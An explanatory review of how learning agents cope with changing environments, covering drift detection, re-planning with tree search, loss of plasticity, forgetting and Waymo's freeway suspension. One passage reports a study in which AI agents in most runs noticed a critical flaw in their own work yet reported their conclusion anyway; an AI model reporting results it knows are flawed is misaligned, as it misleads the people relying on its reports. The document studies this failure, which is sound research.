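Repeating old tests seems to have been the most useful habit. Agents tended to be better at recognising what was different when they retried cases they had tested before the change. The correlation was modest (0.37) and doesn't prove that the retests caused the improvement. Requiring agents to run more tests raised the average number of distinct test cases from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points. A repeated test isolates the change because everything else about the case is the same, while a new case may give a surprising result for many reasons.

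### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Agents that find a problem often fail to act on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight combinations of models and agent software on 100 scientific research tasks each. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw when reviewing its own work but reported the conclusion anyway.

One agent had to solve six subproblems and was scored on its average result. It correctly identified one result, −12.1, as the main reason its score was low. After one failed attempt to improve that result, the agent spent its remaining effort raising another from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. Raising the worst result halfway to zero would have added about 1.

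An AI judge assigned most of the labels, after a comparison with human experts on 50 runs. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for this group of failures than in those for the others, so the 82.5% is a rough figure. The environment also didn't change during the tasks. But an agent that ignores flaws it has written down is unlikely to respond well when it notices that conditions have changed.

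In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tried to get models to act on what they knew about their own weaknesses. The 16 models, most of them now old, had some idea of which subjects they were weak in. Wang measured how often they attempted tasks in those subjects without help and got them wrong.

| What the model received | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
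| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside system that decided when to get help | 14.3% |

Telling the models about their weaknesses made no difference, but taking the decision away from them greatly reduced confident failures. Part of that reduction comes from the measure, which doesn't count a task as a confident failure once the system has sent it elsewhere. When Wang assumed that the helper would be right about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a useful gain but much smaller than the fall in confident failures.

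Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, read these results as a case of monitoring without control. They argue that most agent designs lack a layer that supervises the whole run, since the usual loops of reflection and retrying tend to fix one answer at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds less evidence for control than for monitoring, and points out that many checks people make out of habit have to be designed into agents. A program outside the model could reject a report until the agent has fixed the flaws it found, but this only works for problems that the agent or the program has detected. According to *SoK* (2026), proactive drift detection is still largely absent for agents' stored skills.

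### What detectors miss

Detectors need feedback, which can arrive late or not at all. Cossu and colleagues note that the standard test for data streams supplies the correct answer to each case before the next case arrives. In practice, a bank may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower will default, so a detector that needs 20 outcomes wouldn't have them until a year after the 20th loan. The bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have defaulted. An organisation can sometimes pay people to check a sample of decisions. If they check 5%, the detector will have its 20 results after about 400 decisions.

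Agents also get no feedback from options they have stopped using, such as the courier's route B. Suppose the courier takes B once every twenty trips and runs a separate Page-Hinkley test on it, with an allowance of 5 minutes and a threshold of 30. When the new bridge cuts the journey from 30 minutes to 10, each trip on B adds 15 to the test's score, and the third sets off the alarm. The alarm therefore takes about 60 trips, compared with 140 for the constant-step learner that relied on its running estimate. Most of the delay is due to the courier rarely trying B.

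A local change can also disappear in an overall average. Suppose an agent works equally often in 100 districts, and its failure rate in one of them rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, well within the allowance. A separate detector in each district would find the change after about 20 tasks there, or 2,000 tasks overall. Together, the 100 detectors would raise a false alarm about once every 360 tasks, the same rate as one overall detector with a threshold of 3.

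The monitor itself can become outdated. If the tasks become harder for everyone, a reference mean of 0.10 is too low, and the alarm will keep going off even though no better strategy exists. Letting the reference mean follow recent results avoids this but hides slow decline. Suppose the mean moves 1% of the way towards each new result, and the failure rate rises by 0.04 percentage points per step. The mean then trails the true rate by about 4 points, which is less than the allowance of 5, so the failure rate can rise from 10% to 50% over 1,000 steps without the trend itself setting off the alarm. A second, fixed reference would reveal the decline. Engineers can also test a monitor by introducing known faults, as Kraishan did with the agents' tools.

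Finally, an agent can't tell from an alarm alone what has changed. A higher failure rate could mean that the environment is different, a sensor has broken, or the agent has lost an old ability while learning something new. Running a frozen copy of an earlier strategy on some of the same tasks can help separate these causes. If the copy still does well, the environment probably still suits the old strategy, and the agent's learning is the more likely cause. If both do badly, the cause is probably outside the strategy, and the next step is to check whether the sensors still give correct readings.

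## When does re-planning help?

Re-planning can save an agent a long period of relearning once it knows what has changed. A learned strategy stores conclusions, such as "take route A from the depot", without the reasons for them. If a bridge closes, the agent has to find out by trial which conclusions depended on the bridge. An agent that re-plans keeps a model of its environment, such as a road map with journey times, and uses it to compute a new course of action from its current situation. As soon as the map shows the bridge as closed, every new plan avoids it.

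*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a city deciding where its ambulances should wait for calls. If unexpected congestion changes the travel times, the service can't stop work while it retrains a neural network. Planning from scratch is also hard, because there are about 7 × 10²⁵ ways to assign 20 ambulances to 30 waiting places, far more than any planner could check (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey, 2022, *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search*).

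### Searching a tree of possible futures

Monte Carlo tree search is a common way to plan when there are too many possibilities to check. The agent uses its model as a simulator and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. It builds a tree with the current situation at the root. Each branch is an action, and it leads to a situation that the action could produce. The agent repeats four steps:

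1. Selection: starting at the root, follow promising branches until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add a new situation there.
3. Rollout: simulate what happens next, usually with random actions, and add up the rewards.
4. Back-propagation: use the total to update the average reward of every branch on the path.

To select a branch, the agent picks the one with the highest score:

score = average reward + c × √( ln(visits to the situation) / visits to the branch )

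The second term is larger for branches the agent has tried less often, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose the agent has run 100 simulations from a junction. It went left in 80 of them, for an average reward of 6, and right in 20, for an average of 5. With c = 5, left scores 7.2 and right scores 7.4, so the next simulation goes right. This is the UCB rule from bandit problems, applied at every junction in the tree.

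When its search time runs out, the agent takes the action that looks best, observes the result and searches again from the new situation. With unlimited simulations, the search converges to the best action, but in a large environment it may need far more simulations than the agent has time for.

### Combining an old strategy with a new search

After a change, the agent has two imperfect guides. Its old strategy contains value estimates from long training, but under conditions that no longer hold. A fresh search uses the new conditions, but its estimates are noisy because they come from few simulations. Policy-Augmented search, the method of Pettet and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the two and picks the action with the highest result:

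score = α × old value + (1 − α) × search value

Suppose a courier's old values are 10 for left and 8 for right, while a new search gives 4 for left and 7 for right.

| Weight α on the old values | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Right |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | Right |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 7.8 | Left |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Left |

Left scores 4 + 6α and right scores 7 + α, so the choice flips at α = 0.6.

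Pettet and colleagues proved that the method picks the best action whenever

α × ε + (1 − α) × δ ≤ ψ / 2

Here ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search values, and ψ is the true gap between the best action and the next best. The left side is the largest possible error in any action's score. If the best action's score is too low by that amount and another's is too high by as much, the errors can close a gap of twice that size.

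If the search values in the example are exactly right, then δ is 0, ε is 6 and ψ is 3, so the guarantee holds only up to α = 0.25. The choice stays correct up to α = 0.6, because the old values are too high for both directions and the errors partly cancel. The guarantee doesn't account for this cancellation, so it is always strongest at α = 0 or α = 1, whichever relies on the guide with the smaller maximum error. The theorem therefore doesn't justify mixing the two guides, and any benefit from mixing has to be shown by experiment.

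The theory also gives little indication of how wrong the old values are likely to be. Pettet and colleagues derive a limit on ε from the size of the change in the environment, but they acknowledge that the limit is loose. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments, it exceeds the largest possible error once the next-state probabilities for some action change by a total of more than about 0.02. The total is 1.33 in one of their tests, so the limit is uninformative there.

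### What the experiments found

Pettet and colleagues trained agents in four simple environments and then changed the conditions. In cart pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 2,500 steps, and the researchers changed the gravity or a mass. In frozen lake and cliff walking, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole or off an edge, and they made the ground more slippery. In lunar lander, the agent lands a rocket, and they added wind.

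They compared the method with the old strategy alone, plain tree search, and AlphaZero, the Go and chess program that uses a trained network within its tree search to guide it. The method took about 80 seconds to choose α by trying several weights in short simulations.

| Environment after the change | Old strategy | Plain search | AlphaZero | Policy-Augmented search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, gravity five times normal | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
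| Cart pole, gravity 51 times normal | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Cart pole, mass raised from 0.1 to 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen lake, one move in three goes as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff walking, slipperiness 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Lunar lander, wind setting 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

Mixing the old values with search clearly helped in cart pole with five times normal gravity. The old strategy dropped the pole almost at once and search alone lasted 779 steps, but the combination lasted the maximum number of steps. The old values were still useful even though the strategy based on them had failed.

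In other environments, the method did well by choosing the better guide. It scored the same as plain search in cliff-walking at every level of slipperiness above zero, and the same as the old strategy in lunar-lander. AlphaZero did better when the cart-pole mass rose to 1.2 or 1.3 kg. The 2022 version of the method, which used the old values inside the search tree, had no clear advantage over plain search when the cart's mass was 25 kg instead of 1 kg, at any weighting of those values the researchers tried.

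Running the method with 100 simulations took about 49 seconds, while retraining the old strategy took 430 seconds and retraining AlphaZero took almost nine hours. Re-planning's advantage is temporary, because once a network is retrained it responds almost instantly, while a planner has to search before every action. Pettet and colleagues intend their method for use after a change is detected and before retraining finishes.

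The drawback of a fixed α is that the old values keep the same influence however much the agent searches. *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (Zhang and Lan, 2025) instead uses old values to set an upper limit on what each action could be worth in the new task. The limit is the old estimate plus one margin for the difference between the tasks and another for sampling noise, and the action's value is very unlikely to exceed it. If the old estimate is 5 and the margins are 2 and 1, the action is almost certainly worth no more than 8, so the search can ignore it if another action is worth 9. As the agent runs more simulations, its own estimates become more precise than the limit, which then no longer affects the search.

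In tests, this made the search converge three to four times faster. The speedup is largest when the tasks are similar. It also depends on measuring that similarity accurately, because an agent that underestimates the difference between them could set the ceiling too low and dismiss the best action.

### Planning for the worst

An up-to-date model can go out of date while the agent carries out its plan. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows the current conditions exactly but not how they will change. They assume only a limit on the speed of change. (The variation budget in the regret bounds limits the total instead.) If the expected reward for an action can change by at most L per step, then

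worst reward k steps from now = current reward − L × k

Suppose a courier can take a job that pays 8 and is one step away, or a job that pays 10 and is six steps away, and pay can change by 0.5 per step. In the worst case, the near job pays 7.5 and the distant one pays 7, so a cautious courier takes the near job. A courier who assumes pay will stay the same takes the distant one.

The likely results of an action can change too, so RATS (risk-averse tree search) assumes the environment will change in the worst way for the agent. At each point in the tree, it lowers the reward and shifts probability towards the worst next situation as far as the limit allows. It then picks the action with the highest worst-case total reward. After each real step, the agent gets a new model of the current conditions and searches again.

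Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid where an agent starts in the middle and can cross a bridge on either side to reach a goal. The goal on the right is closer. Both bridges are safe at first, but one or both become slippery over time, and the penalty for falling is as large as the reward for reaching a goal. RATS always went left because the shorter route would be dangerous if it became slippery, while a planner that assumed conditions would stay the same always went right.

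RATS did much better when only the right bridge became slippery, but when only the left one did, it took a longer and more dangerous route with no benefit. Its results varied less overall, and it had the best average over the worst 5% of runs. On that measure it beat even a planner that knew in advance how the bridges would change, because that planner maximised the average over all runs.

How cautious the agent is depends on L, which somebody has to estimate. If the courier estimates that pay can change by only 0.2 per step, the distant job is worth at least 8.8 and becomes the better choice. The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, while an estimate that is too high makes the agent avoid anything that takes time to reach. Assuming a limit on the rate of change also rules out sudden changes, such as a road closure.

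Worst-case planning also takes a lot of computation. With 10 states and 4 actions, a search six steps deep can have 40⁶ (about 4 billion) branches, and each further step multiplies that by 40. Lecarpentier and Rachelson leave larger problems to future work.

### Choosing between planning and reacting

Planning takes time, and the delay can outweigh the benefit of a better decision. If an ambulance dispatcher spends 60 seconds finding a route that saves 40, the patient waits 20 seconds longer. An agent should plan only when the likely improvement is worth the delay.

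Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an agent to make this decision. It could use a fast strategy for the next action or compute a short, medium or long plan and carry it out. Every action took one unit of time, and planning took another half unit per step. A ten-step plan took 15 units in all, so it was worth making only if the fast strategy would have needed more than 15 actions to get as far.

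The fast strategy consisted of four neural networks that had learned to copy the planner on half of the tasks, and it often performed poorly on the other half. The agent chose between planning and reacting based on the networks' uncertainty about the next action, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, each over the last four decisions.

| Average time to finish | Learned choice | Always react | Always plan, at the best fixed length |
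|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The learned choice was fastest in all five environments, and its lead over the best fixed length ranged from 4% in open navigation to 59% with the robot arm. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty signal, the average time rose from 24.1 to 36.8.

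The agent planned less as planning required more resources. It also made fewer long plans when its actions sometimes went wrong, since it carried out each plan to the end without checking it. If each step has a 95% chance of going as predicted, a three-step plan has an 86% chance of staying on course, but a 15-step plan has a 46% chance.

Labiosa and Hanna also let the fast strategy learn from the planner's solutions. As that strategy improved, the agent stopped planning altogether. They leave open whether the agent would detect that its strategy was getting worse, which is the more important question in a changing environment. Uncertainty is probably better at revealing unfamiliar situations than at revealing outdated knowledge. If a familiar street becomes one-way and nothing in the agent's observations shows it, all four networks will still output the old turn with high confidence.

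There is less evidence about when language-model agents should re-plan. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo et al., 2026) describes a system of five cooperating language-model agents that operates Android phones. The system re-plans when part of a task fails, and a loop detector can force it to re-plan when it keeps repeating itself. On 90 tasks, it succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a single agent, but it took 281 seconds per task instead of 137. Without the loop detector, its success rate was 80.0%, which was not significantly different. The system could still re-plan for other reasons, so this result shows only that the loop detector added little on these tasks.

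### When the model is wrong

A planner can only find the action that is best according to its model. Suppose a courier's map shows a 10-minute trip over a bridge, but roadworks have raised it to 40 minutes, and another route takes 25. The planner will choose the bridge whether it runs a hundred simulations or a million, because extra simulations make its estimate of the trip more precise but still use the outdated 10-minute figure.

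An update can also introduce an error. In the earlier example, the search valued right at 7 and left at 4. If the reported change was a false alarm, the old values of 10 for left and 8 for right are still correct, and a courier that relies only on the search will turn the wrong way. A weight above 0.6 on the old values would prevent this mistake, but it would also keep the courier going left if the change were real. The weight should therefore depend on how likely the new model is to be right. The short simulations that Pettet and colleagues use to choose α can't measure that likelihood, because they run on the same model.

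Most of the evidence for re-planning comes from agents that received an accurate model of current conditions. Labiosa and Hanna's planner had a perfect model of an environment that did not change while it planned. RATS received an exact model of current conditions at every step. Pettet and colleagues tested an inaccurate model by adding random errors to the agent's estimate of gravity, and their method still beat AlphaZero in most of those tests. But that agent's model still included gravity, whereas a planner whose map omits a road closure has no sign that anything is wrong.

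An agent has to detect a change, identify it and correct its model before re-planning can help. Many language-model agents in *AdaExploreBench* struggled to identify the change. Re-planning after every action limits the damage from a wrong model, because the agent can compare each prediction with what happened. This works only if the agent can recover from its first mistake.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

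Road construction is a common local, temporary change that a driverless car has to handle immediately. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

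Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. An earlier recall followed incidents in which cars had driven past signs for closed ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The department said the cars continued to enter active construction zones after the corrections.

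Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers, 2026) and concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes or did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

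These facts don't show which part of the system failed. The cars may not have recognised the closures, or may have recognised them and responded badly. Faster re-planning would help only in some of these cases.

Waymo's overall safety record did not reveal the problem. The company says its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. An average like this can hide a local failure, especially one that has not yet hurt anyone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, added that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a system that is no longer on the road.

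A regulator and Waymo, rather than the cars themselves, responded by limiting where the cars could drive. Waymo continued to carry passengers on surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By late November it had no final fix for the freeway problem, according to Hale. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

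## Why can continued learning destroy old skills or the capacity for new ones?

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its units, so it can't fix one mistake in isolation the way a planner can correct one road on its map. Training on new data changes weights that old skills depend on, which can destroy those skills. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Long training can also leave the weights in a state where further training achieves little, which is called loss of plasticity. An agent that keeps learning to adapt to a changing environment risks both problems.

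### Networks that learn less and less

Psychologists noticed loss of plasticity in small neural networks around the year 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe it can be in more modern networks. The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

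On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model, which only takes a weighted sum of the pixels, and at some step sizes it did worse.

In another test, the network started with five classes of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting was not a factor. Dohare and colleagues compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same images. At first the earlier training helped, but after 40 classes the network's accuracy began to fall, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch.

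They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using PPO, the algorithm from the AgarCL experiments. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode.

Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) explain in *AltNet* that a reinforcement learner creates its own non-stationarity. As its strategy changes, it visits different situations. Many algorithms also train on their own predictions of future reward, which keep changing. This may help explain the collapse at constant friction.

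### What changes inside the network

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers have proposed several reasons why these steps might stop reducing the error.

Units can become inactive. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and a slight change in its weights makes no difference. The gradient is then zero, so training can't reactivate the unit. Most units in the walking robot's network became inactive during the constant-friction experiment.

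Weights also tend to grow, which slows learning in many networks. These networks rescale the signals between layers, so the output depends on the relative sizes of a layer's weights and hardly at all on their overall size. An update of 0.1 at right angles to a set of weights of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees. If the length has grown to 10, the same update turns it by about 0.6 degrees.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose that these faults are aspects of a single problem. They analyse a simplified network in which the error on a new task splits into separate components, each shrinking at its own rate:

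share of a component left after K steps = (1 − step size × λ)^K

Here λ measures how strongly changes to the weights affect that component. It also corresponds to the curvature of the error, or how quickly the error's slope changes as the weights move. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with λ = 1 almost vanishes, but 90% of a component with λ = 0.01 remains. Prakash and colleagues found that as a network learns task after task, most of the λ values fall towards zero, which they call spectral collapse. The network can then learn a new task quickly only if the error lies in the few directions that still respond to changes in the weights.

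In the ImageNet experiments, networks with more usable directions at the start of a task reached higher accuracy by the end. Remedies for inactive units and remedies for large weights also prevented the collapse, which supports the idea of a common cause. But the evidence from full-sized networks is still correlational.

A general measure of a network's health can also miss a fault that matters for the next task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing a network that represents all but two of its possible inputs distinctly. With 100 inputs, for example, it would score 98 out of 100 on rank, a standard measure of the diversity of a network's internal representation. The new task is to give different answers to the remaining two inputs. The gradient for this task is exactly zero, so the network never learns it. The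 example is artificial, but it means that engineers can't certify a network as plastic without considering what it will have to learn. The paper instead proposes a measure that uses the new task's labels. In the paper's experiments, this measure predicted more reliably which saved versions of a network would learn well.

### Language models trained on eight languages in turn

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) carried out a smaller version in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model learned from 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English, then from the same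 amount of each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then repeated with new text.

After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the original never saw. They measured how quickly the copy's errors fell and then discarded it. If the copies learned Vietnamese more slowly from one cycle to the next, the original was losing plasticity.

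All the models eventually showed this decline. The two smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. Larger models also gained more before their decline began. The largest model's best score on Vietnamese was more than 1.5% better than its score after the first cycle.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which decline began:

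number of 5-billion-token tasks before decline = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × parameters^0.8269

| Parameters | Tasks before decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 138 | 0.7 trillion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the models in the study, and some of the smaller models fitted the curve poorly. The extrapolations still agree with an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues. In that work, models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent sign of this after the same amount.

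The effect was also small, and differences in how well each language prepares a model for Vietnamese often hid it until the researchers restricted their measurements to similar languages. The models were learning somewhat more slowly, unlike the robot that could no longer walk.

None of the usual explanations for plasticity loss matched its timing. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and its share of such units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. The 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank for a dozen cycles after its decline began.

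### Does gradual change prevent the loss?

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks suddenly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that this exaggerates the loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task gave the images new random labels. When the tasks switched suddenly, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

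Liu and Mou then made the switches gradual, fading the old labels into an even spread over all the classes before fading in the new ones. A two-step transition helped a little. With 50 steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect, although they reported a minor loss after task 35. For a small language model that had to learn invented ciphers, they instead mixed the data, raising the share of examples from the new task from 0% to 100%. This also largely preserved the model's ability to learn.

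In their explanation, the error is a landscape, and training has brought the network to the bottom of a valley. A sudden change of task replaces the landscape and may leave the network stuck in a valley where the error is still high. A slight change only moves the valley floor, so the network can follow it. Liu and Mou prove that the network can keep following if the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped and each change distorts the landscape by a small enough amount.

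However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the task never changed. All three still became slower at learning Vietnamese. Switching between languages sped up the decline. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its first score after 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated, compared with 475 billion when they were mixed.

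The two studies may be measuring different abilities. Liu and Mou tested whether a network can keep up with slow changes. The Vietnamese test shows whether a model can still adapt to a sudden change after long training on a steady mixture. A network could keep the first ability while losing the second. Training also lasted far longer in the language-model study, so a slow decline had more time to appear. Gradual change seems to remove much of the damage from abrupt switches, but there is little reason to expect it to remove the effect of long training itself.

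Liu and Mou suggest that engineers could blend old and new data even when the environment changes abruptly. This might protect the network, but the agent still has to act in the new conditions before it has fully trained on them.

### Restoring the capacity to learn

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units during ordinary training. It scores each unit by a running average of

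size of its output × total size of its outgoing weights

so a unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later layers barely use it. From time to time, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros prevent the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it the lowest possible score, so the algorithm protects new units from replacement for a set number of updates. In the test with 100 classes of image, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

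Resetting the whole network restores plasticity more completely, but performance collapses until the network has relearned its task. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the collapse by using two networks, one that acts and another that learns from the first one's recorded experience. At fixed intervals the networks swap roles, and the one that has just stopped acting is wiped and starts learning again. On simulated robots, this method had the best overall learning curve in seven of eight comparisons, about 12% better on average than ordinary resets. However, these tasks were stationary. In a changing environment, the newly wiped network would have learned partly from outdated experience.

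A gentler approach is to penalise weights for moving away from good values. The common version, L2 regularisation, pulls every weight towards zero. This kept the walking robot learning, but its weights became so small that it couldn't settle on good behaviour. Another version pulls each weight towards its random value from before training, when the network was most plastic. If the best weight for a task is 3 and the weight started at 0.5, a pull one tenth as strong as the task's leaves it at about 2.8. The network loses a little accuracy on every task but stays closer to a state from which it can learn.

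Spectral methods act on each layer as a whole. One keeps the layer's largest stretching factor close to 1, so signals and gradients neither explode nor fade as they pass through. Prakash and colleagues instead combine L2 regularisation with a bonus for keeping the units' activity diverse. They compared the main remedies on four problems: the ImageNet pairs, the growing set of image classes, the robot with changing friction, and handwritten digits with scrambled pixels.

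| Method | Where it failed to preserve plasticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All four problems |
| L2 regularisation | ImageNet pairs |
| L2 with rescaled signals between layers | Scrambled digits |
| Continual backpropagation | Growing set of classes |
| Spectral regularisation | Growing set of classes (and training took about twice as long) |
| Diversity bonus alone | All four problems |
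| L2 with diversity bonus | None |

A paper's own method often does best in its comparison. The entries for L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation are more surprising, because each failed here on the same problem where Dohare and colleagues had found that it worked. Both teams searched for good settings. The most likely explanation is that these remedies are sensitive to details of the network and its training, so engineers would have to test them on their own system over a long run before relying on them.

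### Protecting old skills

A plastic network can still lose its old skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects them by slowing changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. When a task ends, the agent estimates an importance F for each weight, based on how strongly small changes to that weight would alter the probabilities of its actions. It then trains on the next task with an added penalty:

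total loss = loss on new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

This λ sets the strength of the protection and is unrelated to the λ for curvature. Suppose two weights are both 0 after the old task, and the new task pulls both toward 1 with equal strength. If λ × F is 9 for the important weight and 0.1 for the unimportant one, the important weight moves only to 0.1, while the unimportant one moves to 0.91.

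EWC requires known task boundaries. The basic version also adds a new penalty after every task, which leaves less and less freedom to learn. EWC holds weights at the values that training produced, which directly conflicts with pulling them back to their starting values.

In replay, the agent stores past experience and mixes it with new experience in every update, so it keeps practising its old skills. This takes memory and assumes that the old experience is still correct. If half of the courier's updates for route A replay 20-minute trips from before the roadworks and half use new 40-minute trips, the estimate settles around 30 minutes. Route B also takes 30 minutes, so the courier would see no reason to prefer it, even though it is now 10 minutes faster than A.

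### Forgetting on purpose

After real drift, old knowledge is wrong and an agent may do better without it. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, consider an agent with a single machine that may change at any time, as happens when industrial equipment wears out. Their method adds a step to value-based learning. It repeatedly picks situations at random and moves the agent's estimates for them slightly towards a baseline b:

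new value = (1 − η) × old value + η × b

In situations the agent visits often, experience keeps correcting the estimate. In other situations, the estimate gradually returns to the baseline b. With η = 0.01 and b = 0, a value of 100 falls to about 37 after 100 steps without correction.

The method grew out of a simpler rule that biologists use to model rodents' choices. Under that rule, the value of every option not taken decays. This would help the courier who never discovers the new bridge on route B. Suppose the estimate for B starts at 30 minutes and moves 1% of the way towards an optimistic 15 with each trip on A. After 110 trips it drops below 20, and the courier tries B and finds it now takes 10 minutes. If there were no bridge, one slow trip would push the estimate back above 20 and the courier would return to A, though it would still check B every twenty trips or so.

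Störck and colleagues show that if an agent knew whether its old value or the baseline was further from the truth, it should forget the old value completely in the first case and not at all in the second. Because the agent doesn't know this, a small η is a compromise.

Adding value decay improved the original algorithm in all six changing environments tested. In one, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill while the engine loses power. The original algorithm came to greatly overestimate the value of positions near the top. With value decay, the algorithm explored again when its usual swing stopped working, and it reached the top in nearly all cases. The method had the best average rank across the six environments, but its narrow lead over PPO wasn't statistically significant. It requires a way to generate plausible situations at random, which is easy for the joint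 angles of a robot arm but hard for camera images.

### Fast and slow learners

When conditions come and go, an agent needs to adapt without losing what it will need again. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* uses several copies of the same learned knowledge, linked in a chain from the fastest-changing to the slowest. New experience changes the fastest copy first. Some of that change passes on to the slower copies, which in turn pull the fastest one back towards their own values. The fastest copy therefore follows current conditions, while the slower ones hold a longer-term average.

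The copies store successor features, which separate what will happen from how much it is worth:

value of an action = sum over features of (expected future amount × reward per unit)

Suppose a courier's plan leads to 40 minutes of driving and 6 deliveries. If each minute loses 1 point and each delivery earns 10, the plan is worth 20 points. If deliveries later earn 12, the forecast of 40 minutes and 6 deliveries still holds, and only the plan's value changes, to 32 points.

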